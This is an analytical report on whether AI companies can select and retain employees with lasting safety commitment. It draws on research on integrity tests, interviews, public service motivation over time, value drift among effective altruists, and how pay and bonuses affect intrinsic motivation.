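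Their results for misconduct matter more here. Validity was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when the evidence came from company records and 0.11 when it came from other people. A likely reason is that someone who admits to bad behaviour on the test will also admit to it on a later questionnaire, while a careful liar looks good on both. Records and colleagues also miss a lot of misconduct, so the two lower figures may understate the tests' validity. But if validity is 0.11, a person with an above-average integrity score has about a 54% chance of behaving better than average, compared with 50% by chance.

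Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, defended their earlier, higher estimate. They objected that the new review covered only some of the available studies and included scales that were not integrity tests. In reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) reported that only about 30% of the older studies that could be obtained met its standards for inclusion. Sackett's 2022 review later put the figure for job performance at 0.31, between the two earlier estimates. The gap between what people admit and what others observe remains, and it would affect a company that checked its culture interview by surveying staff about their own commitment.

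*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical-report version of the 1993 review, identified two further problems that an AI company would face. Studies that compare current employees' scores with conduct already on file may overstate how well a test works on applicants, who have more reason to fake their answers. The tests also predicted a broad category of disruptive behaviour better than they predicted theft alone, and signing off a dangerous release is an even narrower and much rarer act than theft.

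Personality questionnaires do no better. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dependable, had a validity of 0.19 for job performance in the 2022 review. It also has no clear link to safety commitment, because a conscientious engineer may work hard to ship a risky model on time. Public service motivation scales come closer to measuring safety commitment, but they mostly measure caring, and any applicant can see that "strongly agree" is the better response to a statement about risking personal loss to help society.

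### References, vetting and games

A reference draws on what someone else saw, so a candidate cannot fake it by speaking well. But candidates choose their referees, who tend to be kind. A friend who refers someone to Google DeepMind and vouches for their alignment with the mission has probably heard them talk about it far more often than they have seen them give up anything for it. References can also count against candidates who acted well. A manager may remember an engineer as difficult because she once held up a product over a safety fault. An employer would learn more by choosing the referees itself, including a colleague who disagreed with the candidate in a dispute like that, and asking each of them about one specific event.

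Security vetting draws on official records, which are hard to fake. The British checks can catch a person with a fraud dismissal or a serious conviction, but nearly everyone who applies to a government research team will pass. A clean record is weak evidence that someone would give up a large sum on principle. Willingness to accept AISI's pay may be better evidence. Most of its offers for the cyber and autonomous systems team fall between £65,000 and £145,000, so a researcher who could earn several times as much at a frontier company makes a real sacrifice by accepting, at least if they stay.

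In behavioural games, people make small choices involving real money instead of answering questions. Brock, Lange and Leonard (2016) asked clinicians in Tanzania to divide money between themselves and a stranger, and separately measured how thoroughly they examined and questioned their patients. The more generous clinicians also tended to take more care with patients. Hanna and Wang's dice game revealed cheating among Indian students. They also gave it to government nurses, and the nurses who appeared to cheat were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

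These are among the better results in the field, because researchers observed both the choice and the conduct. But neither study used the game to choose staff, so the clinicians had no job to win by being generous. If an AI company watched applicants divide $100, any sensible applicant would give away most of it for a better chance at a $400,000 salary, and the game would measure whether applicants understood the situation rather than how generous they were. Both studies also looked at behaviour in people's existing jobs, and they don't show whether a generous clinician would be just as careful five years later, or after becoming rich.

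### Costly choices in the past

The most promising evidence is a costly signal from before the candidate applied. It works only if someone without the commitment would be worse off making the same choice. Suppose a year of unpaid safety research costs an engineer $300,000 in lost earnings, but feels like a loss of only $100,000 to one who values the work itself. The year also raises the chance of a job at a frontier company by ten percentage points. If that job is worth $2 million more than the alternatives, the higher chance is worth $200,000. That outweighs the committed engineer's loss but not the other engineer's, so only the committed engineer takes the year.

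If the job is worth $4 million more, the higher chance of getting it is worth $400,000, and both engineers take the year. Large rewards therefore make signals unreliable when people can produce them to win the reward. The average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the company's initial share price in November 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). Early employees' enormous holdings raise that average, and a new hire should expect far less. Still, the sums are large enough that an ambitious person might rationally spend a year or two building a record of concern about AI. Candidates can't signal commitment by asking for less money either, because Anthropic's offers are fixed.

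An employer can avoid some of this by looking at when and why a candidate made a choice. For example, a programmer who reported a dosing fault in hospital software in 2016, against her manager's wishes, and lost her job could not have done it to impress an AI company ten years later. A prospective employer could check her account with the regulator that received her report and with former colleagues who remember the argument. Her conduct also resembles what an AI company needs, because she blocked something her employer wanted.

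Giving away money is weaker evidence of commitment than blocking a release, because it makes no enemies at work, but it is easier to document. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company matches donated shares one for one, up to a quarter of an employee's grant. Someone who donated that quarter could prove it when applying elsewhere, and the matching does not reduce what they gave up.

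Past choices have serious drawbacks as a test of commitment. A 24-year-old may never have had the chance to give up anything important, and someone from a poor family may never have been able to afford to. An employer that demands a dramatic past sacrifice will turn away many people who would have made one, and it may hire people whose commitment has since faded. The logic of the test is sound, but nobody seems to have studied whether people with such records behave differently from their colleagues after joining rich companies.

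### How far screening can raise the committed share

Whether a tool is good enough depends on how many applicants have the trait. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 applicants are durably committed. A culture interview passes 80% of them and 40% of the other 800. That lets through 160 committed people and 320 others, so a third of those who pass are committed. The interview's validity is about 0.32, which would be respectable for any selection tool and is optimistic for a culture interview.

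Now suppose coaching teaches the uncommitted applicants what to say, and 70% of them pass. That adds up to 560 people, alongside the same 160 committed ones. The committed share of those who pass falls to 22%, almost the same as with no interview, and the validity drops to about 0.09.

A separate, stricter check looks for past conduct that required sacrifice. It passes half of the committed people and 10% of the others. The table shows the results of combining this check with the interview, assuming that within each group, passing one doesn't change a person's chance of passing the other.

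| Screen (invented figures) | Committed people who pass, of 200 | Others who pass, of 800 | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview without coaching | 160 | 320 | 33% |
| Interview with coaching | 160 | 560 | 22% |
| Past-conduct check alone | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Check plus interview without coaching | 80 | 32 | 71% |
| Check plus interview with coaching | 80 | 56 | 59% |

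The check separates committed from uncommitted applicants better than the interview does. An uncommitted applicant is one-fifth as likely as a committed one to pass the check, but half as likely to pass the interview without coaching. With coaching, adding the interview to the check raises the committed share by only three percentage points and rejects another 20 committed people.

Using both tools without coaching rejects 120 of the 200 committed applicants, or 60%. A funder choosing six people for a safety board could accept that loss. A company that needs thousands of engineers would find it much harder to accept, because only 112 of every 1,000 applicants get through, before any test of skill.

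The 71% also depends on the interview and the check of past conduct catching different people. A confident storyteller might both charm the interviewer and exaggerate a past sacrifice. If uncommitted people who pass the interview then pass the check 20% of the time instead of 10%, the committed share of those who pass both falls from 71% to 56%. This is a reason for someone who doesn't know how the interview went to verify past conduct through documents and referees.

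The share of hires who are committed also falls when fewer of the applicants are. If rising pay draws in so many other applicants that only 10% are committed, the interview raises that share to 18% when candidates haven't been coached. An employer that keeps using the same questions may not notice that its workforce has changed.

### Growth can dilute a committed workforce

Hiring can lower the share of committed people at a company even if nobody leaves and nobody's values change. Suppose, in another invented example, that 200 people work at a young AI company and 80% of them are committed. It grows to 5,000 by hiring 4,800 people through the interview without coaching, so a third of the newcomers are committed. The company then has 160 original committed people and 1,600 new ones, for a total of 1,760 out of 5,000, or about 35%.

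Most of the change comes early. Committed staff are no longer a majority once the company passes 560 people, and their share then falls slowly towards 33%, the proportion of committed people among those hired through the interview. The founders' generation is only 4% of the final workforce, so their commitment hardly affects the total. To keep a committed majority at 5,000 people, the company would need nearly half of its new hires to be committed. With coaching, the interview would leave it with 25%.

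The stricter combination of tools would keep the share at 72%, but only 11% of applicants would pass, so the company would need about 43,000 applicants to fill its 4,800 posts, compared with 10,000 if it used the interview alone. This assumes the company rejects no one for lack of skill.

Anthropic has grown about as quickly as the company in this example. Fore put its workforce at more than 2,500 in August 2026 and 5,300 by December, though the earlier figure may have been out of date. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its early or recent staff is committed, and the real numbers could be much better than the invented ones. But a decent interview and rapid hiring would be enough to explain its chief executive's reported worry about newer employees' motives, without assuming that anyone was corrupted.

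Early employees often still make a company's main decisions, so dilution matters less there than in work spread across many employees, such as running evaluations, reading logs and deciding whether to report a strange result. If a junior engineer doesn't pass on a warning, even a committed executive can't act on it.

### Screening for agreement

Interviewers can observe agreement much more easily than character. A candidate who shares the company's view of AI risk, uses its vocabulary and admires its strategy will seem more committed than one who argues. Interviewers who passed the same interview themselves are more likely to mistake agreement for commitment.

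The Washington Post's reporting gives some reason to worry that Anthropic's culture interview selects for people who share the staff's beliefs. An Anthropic hiring manager reportedly texted an unsuccessful candidate that the culture round was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. The newspaper also described beliefs that staff treat as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. Both beliefs are contested and bear directly on safety. People who think superhuman AI is avoidable are more likely to support stopping work on it, while people who fear China's progress above all are more likely to oppose a long pause. A company that hired only people who accepted both beliefs would turn away many of those who would push hardest for a halt.

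One joking text message is weak evidence, and some evidence points the other way. Bloomberg's reporter said the company wants people who think differently and push back, and the stock question at least raises the possibility of giving up the business.

Interviewers who confuse agreement with commitment pass fewer committed applicants. In the interview example, suppose that half of the 200 committed applicants doubt the company's strategy, and that interviewers therefore pass these doubters at the same 40% rate as uncommitted people. Then 120 committed applicants pass instead of 160, and their share of those who pass falls from 33% to 27%. Doubters go from half of the committed applicants to a third of the committed hires. The doubters who are hired may also learn to keep quiet after noticing which answers got their colleagues hired.

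Employers do need candidates who agree with them to some extent. A person who thinks the company should not exist would probably be miserable there, and a team can't keep debating whether it should exist. But an interviewer can ask candidates for the best argument against the company's strategy and what would make them resign, then score how seriously they answer. A candidate who can say clearly what would make them leave is easier to trust than one who can't imagine a reason to. Having a sceptic of the company score some of the transcripts would also help to show whether the regular interviewers are rewarding courage or flattery.

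### The case for a weak screen

Employers can reasonably defend using interviews that don't identify committed people very well. An hour of conversation takes little time compared with years of employment, and it catches candidates who are openly contemptuous of safety or too careless to hide their contempt. A blunt public warning that the shares might become worthless could also discourage people from applying. If it put off 25% of the uncommitted applicants in the invented example and 5% of the committed ones, the proportion of committed people among those who passed the interview would rise from 33% to 39%. Real applicants would probably respond less strongly.

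Candidates learn in the interview what the company may ask of them. If Anthropic stops a profitable project, it can remind employees that it raised the possibility before they joined. Someone who accepted that possibility in an interview may find it more awkward to lead a revolt, and a manager who wants to halt a training run can point to a stated norm. Dario Amodei works to reinforce such norms after people join. He spends up to 40% of his time on company culture, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*.

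Recruiting on safety may also affect other companies. Amodei asks people who accept an offer to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and he says competitors have adopted some of those practices after hearing this repeatedly. That would be a benefit even if half of the new hires came mainly for the shares. But the request makes their stated reasons weaker evidence of their motives, because the chief executive has told them which kind of reason to give.

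These benefits come from announcing an expectation, so they remain even when everyone knows the question in advance, but the interview loses its value as a test. Since August 2026, anyone who reads the news has been able to prepare an answer about the stock going to zero, so a good answer should change the interviewer's opinion of the candidate very little.

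## How long commitment lasts after hiring

Even an accurate screen is much less useful if commitment fades soon after people start work. The best evidence on this comes from panel studies, which follow the same people over time. Most measure public service motivation (PSM), and their results differ on whether it falls, rises or stays the same.

### The first years in a job

Kjeldsen and Jacobsen (2013), in *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, surveyed Danish physiotherapy students before they graduated and again in their first jobs, one to two years later. Their public service motivation (PSM) fell by about 5% of the scale in public workplaces and 7% in private ones. Something about working in a public organisation seems to have slowed the loss. Different tasks probably don't explain the gap, because Danish physiotherapists do much the same work in both sectors and the government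 pays for most of it. Self-selection doesn't explain it either, because students with high PSM were no more likely to take public jobs.

Kjeldsen also followed Danish social workers and measured the parts of public service motivation separately. Their compassion fell substantially after they started work, their commitment to the public interest barely changed, and their interest in shaping policy rose. She interviewed 16 of them before and after they started. Some had come to suspect that clients exaggerated their illnesses to get benefits. Others were struggling with new computer systems and heavy caseloads, and phoned clients instead of visiting them at home.

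Seven of those in public jobs said colleagues and managers had taught them straight away not to use "the pity argument", an appeal to how sorry they felt for a client, but to describe objectively why the person needed help. That is reasonable to ask of a professional, but it makes the fall in compassion hard to interpret. The social workers may have come to care less, or they may have learned to express concern in a form that managers accept. A new safety researcher whose manager asks for measurements instead of alarm could change in either way, and her survey answers might look the same.

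Strong motivation did not always lead to good conduct. One social worker, who felt her job stopped her from helping people properly, tried to persuade a client's doctor to give a more severe diagnosis so she could extend the client's sickness benefit.

Public service motivation (PSM) rose among Russian graduates, whereas it fell among the Danish physiotherapists. Gans-Morse and colleagues surveyed 804 students at an elite Moscow university in 2016 and heard from 387 of them again after graduation. They could compare PSM before and after graduation for 223 who had jobs in 2019. On a five-point scale, it rose by 0.15 points among the 35 in the public sector and by 0.10 among the 188 in the private sector, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Public employees did score higher in 2019, but mainly because they had already scored higher as students, which points to self-selection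 more than socialization.

### When ideals meet daily work

Researchers often blame a fall in public service motivation (PSM) on reality shock, the clash between a newcomer's ideals and the daily work. *Reality Shock and Public Service Motivation* examines this explanation through interviews with all 15 veterinary inspectors who joined the Dutch food safety authority in 2012. Their job was to protect animal welfare and public health in slaughterhouses. They worked amid noise and stench, often starting at four in the morning, and slaughterhouse workers could be aggressive.

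In the first interviews, 13 of the 15 said that serving these public aims motivated them. About 15 months later, five of the 13 no longer mentioned such motives, and neither of the other two had developed them.

The eight inspectors who kept their motivation had known from the start that they would enforce detailed rules, often alone, against people who would try to get round them. The other five had started with little idea of the work, and one was disappointed that people lied to inspectors' faces. The usual account of reality shock doesn't quite fit these five, because they had hardly any expectations for the job to contradict. Expecting resistance seems to have helped the other eight cope. Some treated it as a game, and some documented their cases more carefully.

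The sample is tiny, and "loss" means only that someone did not bring up public service when an interviewer asked what motivated them. The first interviews also took place during intensive training on the authority's values, which may have prompted people to mention public service. Still, the finding suggests a simple precaution, which is that an AI company could tell new safety staff before they start that colleagues will dispute their results and that some launches will go ahead over their objections. That might prepare them for frustration, but it would not address how becoming rich could affect their commitment.

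### Changes over a decade or more

Young Americans who joined AmeriCorps, a national service programme, became more committed to the public interest while they served. Members typically give 1,700 hours in return for a modest living allowance and $5,500 towards their education. Ward (2014), in *Cultivating Public Service Motivation through AmeriCorps Service*, found that many of the programme's effects were still present seven years later. According to a summary by Gans-Morse and colleagues, members' public service motivation declined over those years, but more slowly than in a comparison group.

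AmeriCorps' *Still Serving* describes a survey sample of more than 1,700 members from 108 programmes. According to Youth Today, the comparison group had qualified for the same posts but had not joined, and both groups were more civic-minded than the general public. This comparison is fairer than one with the general public, but the members still chose to join. Someone who turns down a place may already be losing interest in service or may have a better-paid job waiting, and either could explain a faster decline in the comparison group. If the programme itself caused the difference, a year or so of poorly paid service can build commitment as well as reveal it.

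Values changed less among German civil servants. Vogel and Kroll (2015), in *The Stability and Change of PSM-related Values across Time*, used surveys conducted in 1992, 1995, 2004 and 2008 with 348 people and found that values related to PSM were mostly stable. The values tended to strengthen as people aged and to weaken the longer they belonged to an organisation. These tendencies work against each other in someone who stays in one job, which may partly explain the apparent stability.

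However, the sample included only people who worked in the civil service in all four of those years. It excluded anyone who became disillusioned and left, so the study may overstate how long commitment lasted among everyone who started.

The German peace movement is a closer parallel to AI safety, since its members also organised around a possible catastrophe. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, studied 1,209 highly educated activists and sympathisers between 1999 and 2017, starting when they were 28 on average. Their values kept changing up to age 40, mostly in an encouraging direction. Helping others and protecting the environment became more important to them, while success and social power became less important. A representative panel of the German population showed similar trends.

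These activists, though, reported what mattered to them, not what they had given up for it. Vogel and Kroll cite research showing that attitudes are generally more stable than the related behaviour. An engineer may still rate safety as extremely important at 40 but approve every release she is asked to sign off on.

### Why the results differ

A group's average commitment can stay the same while individual members' commitment changes. Suppose five of ten employees would give up a bonus for the sake of safety. If two of them lose that willingness and two of the others gain it, the average stays the same, but an employer that gave the original five its key posts can now rely on only three of them. The average can also fall without changing who is most committed, if everyone's commitment falls by the same amount.

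A score at hiring helps predict later commitment only if people who start out more committed than their colleagues tend to remain so. *Reality Shock and Public Service Motivation* summarises research by Zachary Oberfield, which found that people's motivation on joining an organisation was the strongest predictor of their motivation over the next two years. This is encouraging for employers who select on motivation.

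Australian adults' values were less steady. In a two-year study that Smallenbroek and colleagues describe, the correlation between people's first and second answers ranged from 0.26 for how much they valued power to 0.58 for how much they valued making their own choices. If the answers follow bell curves, someone who started above average had a 58% to 70% chance of still being above average. Short questionnaires are noisy, so people's real values were probably steadier than their answers.

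Researchers also asked different questions. The Russian students rated the 16 statements in the international PSM scale, the German civil servants answered three questions from a general household survey, and the Dutch inspectors talked about what motivated them. Among the Danish social workers, compassion fell while interest in policy rose. When that happens, a survey with many questions about compassion will show a fall in overall motivation, and one with few may show a rise.

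The timing of follow-up can produce the same sort of disagreement. *Reality Shock and Public Service Motivation* cites a study in which public service motivation dropped after people started work, then returned almost to its original level during the first year. Researchers who followed up early would have found a loss that had almost disappeared later in the year.

People also drop out of the studies. *Evolving Motivation in Public Service* (Miller-Mor-Attias and Vigoda-Gadot, 2022) surveyed 2,799 Israeli students in late 2012, but only 558 (20%) took part in the third survey in early 2015. If people who lose interest in public service are more likely to drop out, the remaining students' answers will overstate the whole group's commitment.

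Follow-up surveys can overstate how many people stay committed if those who lose their commitment are less likely to respond. In an invented example, 1,000 people start out committed, and 700 stay committed while 300 do not. If half of the 700 answer the survey but only a quarter of the 300 do, 350 of the 425 respondents, or 82%, are still committed, when the true figure is 70%. Gans-Morse and colleagues adjusted their results for dropout and found much the same pattern, but researchers can adjust only for what they already knew about the people who dropped out.

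### Whether motivated people stay longer

Resignation records avoid part of this problem because nobody has to answer a second survey. Hassan (2026), in *Motivation, Burnout, and Resignation*, linked officers' 2019 survey answers at a state-level law enforcement agency to records of who resigned over the next three years. Officers whose PSM was one standard deviation higher were 2.8 percentage points less likely to resign, while those whose burnout was one standard deviation higher were 3.5 points more likely to. PSM also seemed to weaken the effect of burnout. The University of Georgia's *Finding meaning in your work may prevent burnout*, which covers a separate study of more than 650 police officers, suggests a reason: people who choose a job to help others find it more meaningful, which may protect them from stress.

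A difference of that size would change a workforce slowly. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 employees are committed and score two standard deviations higher than the rest. If 10% of the committed employees and 15.6% of the others resign within three years, the committed share of the remaining employees rises only to about 31%.

Low turnover at an AI company is poor evidence of commitment, because more committed employees may be either more or less likely to stay. An officer who stays through a hard period puts up with something unpleasant for the sake of the work, but an engineer who stays until her shares vest is doing what anyone who cared about money would do. A more committed colleague may resign in protest.

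### Effective altruists who stay and leave

Effective altruists are the closest population to AI safety staff, but the evidence about how long they stay committed consists mostly of informal counts.

*Empirical data on value drift*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers people its author met during the author's first year in the movement. They had all called themselves effective altruists for at least six months, taken some action such as working for an effective altruist organisation, and stayed in touch. Sixteen had made the cause their main priority by giving away about half their income or doing something equivalent, such as working long hours for one of those organisations. Five years later, nine of the 16 were still doing so. Another 22 had made a lighter commitment, comparable to giving 10% of income, and eight of them had kept it up.

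The author later roughly estimated that three-quarters of the seven people who left the first group had moved down to the lighter commitment, so perhaps two had dropped out altogether. Common reasons for drifting were starting work after university, moving city, marrying and having children. Most of the people who drifted had earlier been very confident that they would stay altruistic, so an AI company should give little weight to a candidate's certainty about their own future commitment.

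The sample is only 16 people, so the true share who keep such a commitment for five years could easily be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. Counting friends probably also understates the losses, because the author tends to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with those who leave, perhaps including some whose commitment faded most.

A retreat held by the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2014 is more encouraging. Six years later, about ten of its 69 attendees had dropped out, including only one of the 24 speakers. But attendees counted as still involved if they did as much as someone who gives 10% of their income, so a person who had planned a whole career around the cause and now only donated could still count. The sample of speakers is also so small that their underlying dropout rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

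Twenty of the speakers were working at effective altruist organisations by 2020, so their salaries, friends and reputations also gave them good reasons to stay involved.

Commitment is also easy to misjudge from a distance. A commenter on *Empirical data on value drift* used public information, mostly job titles, to assess 17 people who had worked on the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011, and concluded that about three-quarters were still highly dedicated. Other readers later reported that one of the apparently dedicated people no longer really identified with the movement. Someone the commenter had been unable to trace had returned to work for the Centre.

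Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, roughly estimated in 2014 that 5% of them dropped out each year. A later estimate, from the movement's 2018 survey, was that 73% of responding members were keeping the pledge, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 45% to 88%. The survey also suggests that less involved people leave at a higher rate. About 1,500 people answered the 2014 edition, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined the movement by 2014. This implies a loss of about 40% in four years, although some of the missing people may have just stopped filling in surveys.

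All of these counts predate the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and was later convicted of fraud. People are probably more likely to leave a movement after a scandal, so rates from quieter years may understate the loss over a whole career. But someone who left after FTX may still have cared as much about AI risk. They may have objected to how the movement's leaders had behaved and carried on with safety work elsewhere.

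### What a small annual loss adds up to

A loss of a few per cent a year adds up over the time it takes an employee's shares to vest. If 3% of committed people lose their commitment each year, 86% still have it after five years (0.97⁵) and 14% have lost it. The table converts the counts from effective altruism in the same way. The meaning of "loss" varies by row, from giving less to disappearing from a survey.

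| Group | Observed loss | Equivalent loss per year | Equivalent loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 speakers at the 2014 retreat | 4% in six years | 0.7% | 3% |
| 45 other people at the retreat | 20% in six years | 3.7% | 17% |
| 17 people who worked on the Centre in 2011 | about 24% in six and a half years | 4% | 19% |
| Giving What We Can members | about 5% a year | 5% | 23% |
| 16 people who made the cause their main priority | 44% in five years | 11% | 44% |
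| People who answered the 2014 survey | about 40% in four years | 12% | 47% |
| 22 people with a lighter commitment | 64% in five years | 18% | 64% |

The range is too wide to justify applying any one row to an AI company, but the differences matter a great deal for a small group with a lot of power. In the first section's example, a majority of a five-member committee had a 94% chance of holding firm when each member's chance was 80%. If each member's chance shrinks by 3% of its value every year, it is 69% after five years, and the majority's chance is 82%. If it shrinks by 12% a year, the majority's chance after five years is 36%.

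These conversions assume that people are equally likely to lose their commitment every year, which is probably wrong. At the retreat, most of the people who later dropped out were newer and less involved. Suppose that 10% of a group lose their commitment in the first year and only 1% of the rest in each later year. The loss over five years is still about 14%, but someone who is still committed after the first year has only about a 5% chance of losing that commitment in the next five. This favours candidates who have already worked on safety for a long time, unless the new job's different colleagues and rewards return them to the higher first-year risk.

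Few if any of the people in these studies faced rewards like those at AI companies. The physiotherapists, inspectors and police officers earned ordinary salaries, and the AmeriCorps members received an allowance. Some effective altruists could have earned much more in finance or technology, but hardly any stood to gain millions of dollars by keeping quiet about a danger at work. Even law students who give up public-interest careers for corporate firms usually choose between far smaller sums. New jobs, marriages and difficult clients were enough to weaken commitment in these studies, so large shareholdings could well weaken it more.

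Safety staff at AI companies work every day with people who share their concerns, which may slow the loss of commitment. Most of the retreat speakers had this advantage too, but some of the other groups did not. Working at a company may also make the loss harder to see, because an employee who stops caring about safety has a strong financial reason to stay and can go on saying the same things in meetings. By contrast, an effective altruist who loses interest tends to stop donating or turning up, and friends notice.

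## How salaries and bonuses affect motivation

High pay could weaken commitment even in people who joined for the right reasons. Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether rewards crowd out intrinsic motivation, but the evidence that a high fixed salary does so is weak. Bonuses are riskier because people put their effort into whatever earns the bonus. A high income from either can also make it harder to resign.

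### Why a reward might backfire

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan attribute crowding out to people's need to feel in charge of what they do. Being rewarded for doing something they already enjoy may make people feel controlled, and they then enjoy it less. For example, a researcher might hunt for flaws in AI models out of curiosity. If her employer starts paying her for each flaw and later stops, she may search less than she did before the payments began.

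Workers can also take a reward as bad news. In a 2003 model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, the employer knows more than the worker about the task or the worker's ability, so the worker takes a generous bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant or that the employer doubts them. If an AI company offered a special payment to anyone who joined its release committee, staff might wonder what was wrong with the post. The effect should fade with experience, since someone who has served for two years already knows what the work is like.

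Bénabou and Tirole (2006) argue in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that payment also spoils the good impression an act makes. An engineer who reports a safety fault for no reward looks principled. If the company pays $20,000 for each report, her colleagues may suspect that she wanted the money. She may come to suspect it herself, because people remember what they did more easily than why they did it.

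### A payment that reduces good conduct

The 2006 model shows how this can make people do less good in total. Suppose people decide how many hours a month to give to a good cause. They give more if they care about it, if someone pays them, and if the hours make them look caring. Observers see the hours but not the reasons. In a simple version of the model, the average number of hours is

c + my + μ/(1 + θ²y²)

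where c is how much people care on average, y is the payment, m is how much they value money and μ is how much they want to look caring. The last term shrinks as the payment grows, because observers put less of a person's effort down to caring. It shrinks faster when θ is large, meaning that people differ more in their appetite for money than in how much they care.

The table uses values from one of Bénabou and Tirole's illustrations (c = 4, m = 1, μ = 14.6 and θ = 0.2), with the cost of effort scaled to one.

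| Payment | Hours from caring | Hours from money | Hours from image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| 15 | 4 | 15 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

With these values, any payment between about 2 and 12.6 produces fewer hours than no payment. This happens only because people care so much about their image. If μ is below about 7.7, higher pay always means more hours. The payment takes away people's chance to show that they care about the cause, but nobody in the model cares about it any less.

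Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment with 238 potential blood donors that fits the model. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed to join a donor programme. Only 30% agreed when the researchers offered about $7, but 53% agreed when they could pass the money to a cancer charity. Payment did not clearly change the men's answers. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women had more reason to appear caring. That is plausible, though the experiment had only about 40 people of each sex in each condition.

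AI companies rarely face this exact problem, since they pay people for a whole job and not for each good deed. The model is more useful for thinking about trust between colleagues. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said everyone there trusts that their colleagues are "working for the right reason". When a job pays extremely well, both a committed colleague and a greedy one would work long hours and show enthusiasm, so this trust needs some other basis.

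### What the experiments found

In a typical experiment on crowding out, people work on an interesting puzzle and some of them receive a reward for it. The researcher then leaves them alone and measures how long they carry on without a reward. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 such studies. Rewards for taking part reduced the time people chose to spend on the activity afterwards by 0.40 standard deviations. Rewards for finishing reduced it by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. If the times follow bell curves, a reduction of 0.40 means that a person from the unrewarded group had about a 61% chance of carrying on longer than one from the rewarded group. The effect on people's reported interest in the activity was less than half that size, and praise increased motivation.

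An earlier review by Judy Cameron and David Pierce found that rewards did hardly any harm to intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the review was seriously flawed. Other critics accept the laboratory evidence of harm but doubt that it applies to jobs. Gerhart and Ledford (2013), in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, call the supposed damage from workplace pay "more smoke than fire".

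The critics have the better case on salaries. The puzzle experiments test whether people keep doing something enjoyable after the reward ends, but a salary continues as long as the job does. Refusing to approve a dangerous release isn't enjoyable, so an employee who does it must have some other motive. The experiments don't show whether pay weakens that kind of motive.

Studies of charity come closer, and their results are mixed. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) reports that students collecting donations raised less when they were paid a little than when they were paid nothing. Other researchers have replicated an experiment from Chao's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (2017). But IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review of the wider evidence, concludes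 that incentives often increase good deeds, though they may also draw people away from other good deeds that nobody rewards.

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, covering more than 212,000 people, to examine how much motivation still matters to people's work when there is also a reward. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.30 when rewards depended directly on performance, as sales commissions do, and 0.45 when the link was looser, as with a base salary. This suggests motivated people are freer to act on their motives when their pay doesn't depend on each result. However, the higher figure comes from only eight samples whose results varied widely, and almost none of the studies changed people's motivation experimentally.

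Cerasoli and colleagues found a clearer difference when they separated the quantity of work from its quality. With incentives and motivation considered together, incentives were the better predictor of how much people produced (a weight of 0.33, against 0.24 for motivation). Motivation was the much better predictor of quality (0.35, against 0.06 for incentives). Checking whether a model hides its abilities depends on quality, because an evaluator can run twice as many tests and still miss the one that would reveal a hidden ability.

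### Rewards and missions in Zambia and Pakistan

Field experiments with health workers show how people respond to a bonus for part of a job that is already worthwhile. In *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) worked with a charity in Zambia that trained 771 hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms and explain how to prevent HIV. Depending on where they worked, the stylists kept none, 10% or 90% of the price of each sale. A fourth group earned no money but got a star stamped on a display in the shop for each sale.

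The stars roughly doubled sales over the year, while even the 90% margin made little difference. But the sums were tiny. The average stylist restocked nine packs at 500 kwacha each, so a 90% margin would have come to about 4,000 kwacha in a year, a tenth of what the charity had paid for attending a day's training. Money did raise sales among the poorest stylists.

The researchers also gave each stylist 12,500 kwacha to keep or to share with a charity for HIV patients. The most generous stylists responded more strongly than the others to both money and stars. If rewards crowded out good motives, these stylists should have responded worst. Instead, the rewards seem to have added to their motivation, at least when the rewarded act was the thing they cared about.

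A bonus at an AI company may reward something other than safety. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, tested a case more like this with government health workers in Pakistan, who were supposed to visit every household in their area each month. They were also supposed to check pregnant women and children and teach families how to prevent disease. Some workers attended three monthly sessions where they watched and discussed a video about the service's mission. Others could earn a bonus of up to 2.9% of their salary for visiting more households. A third group got both. Khan surveyed randomly chosen households to see what the workers did.

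| Group | Households visited in the past month | Change in an index of other tasks (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35.3% | – |
| Mission sessions | 41.0% | +0.125 |
| Bonus | 45.0% | No clear change |
| Both | 42.4% | +0.135 |

Workers who received only the bonus made the most visits but did no more of the other tasks. Those who also attended the mission sessions made fewer visits and so earned less from the bonus, apparently because they spent more effort on work it didn't cover. Child vaccination rose in both groups that attended the sessions, but not in the bonus-only group.

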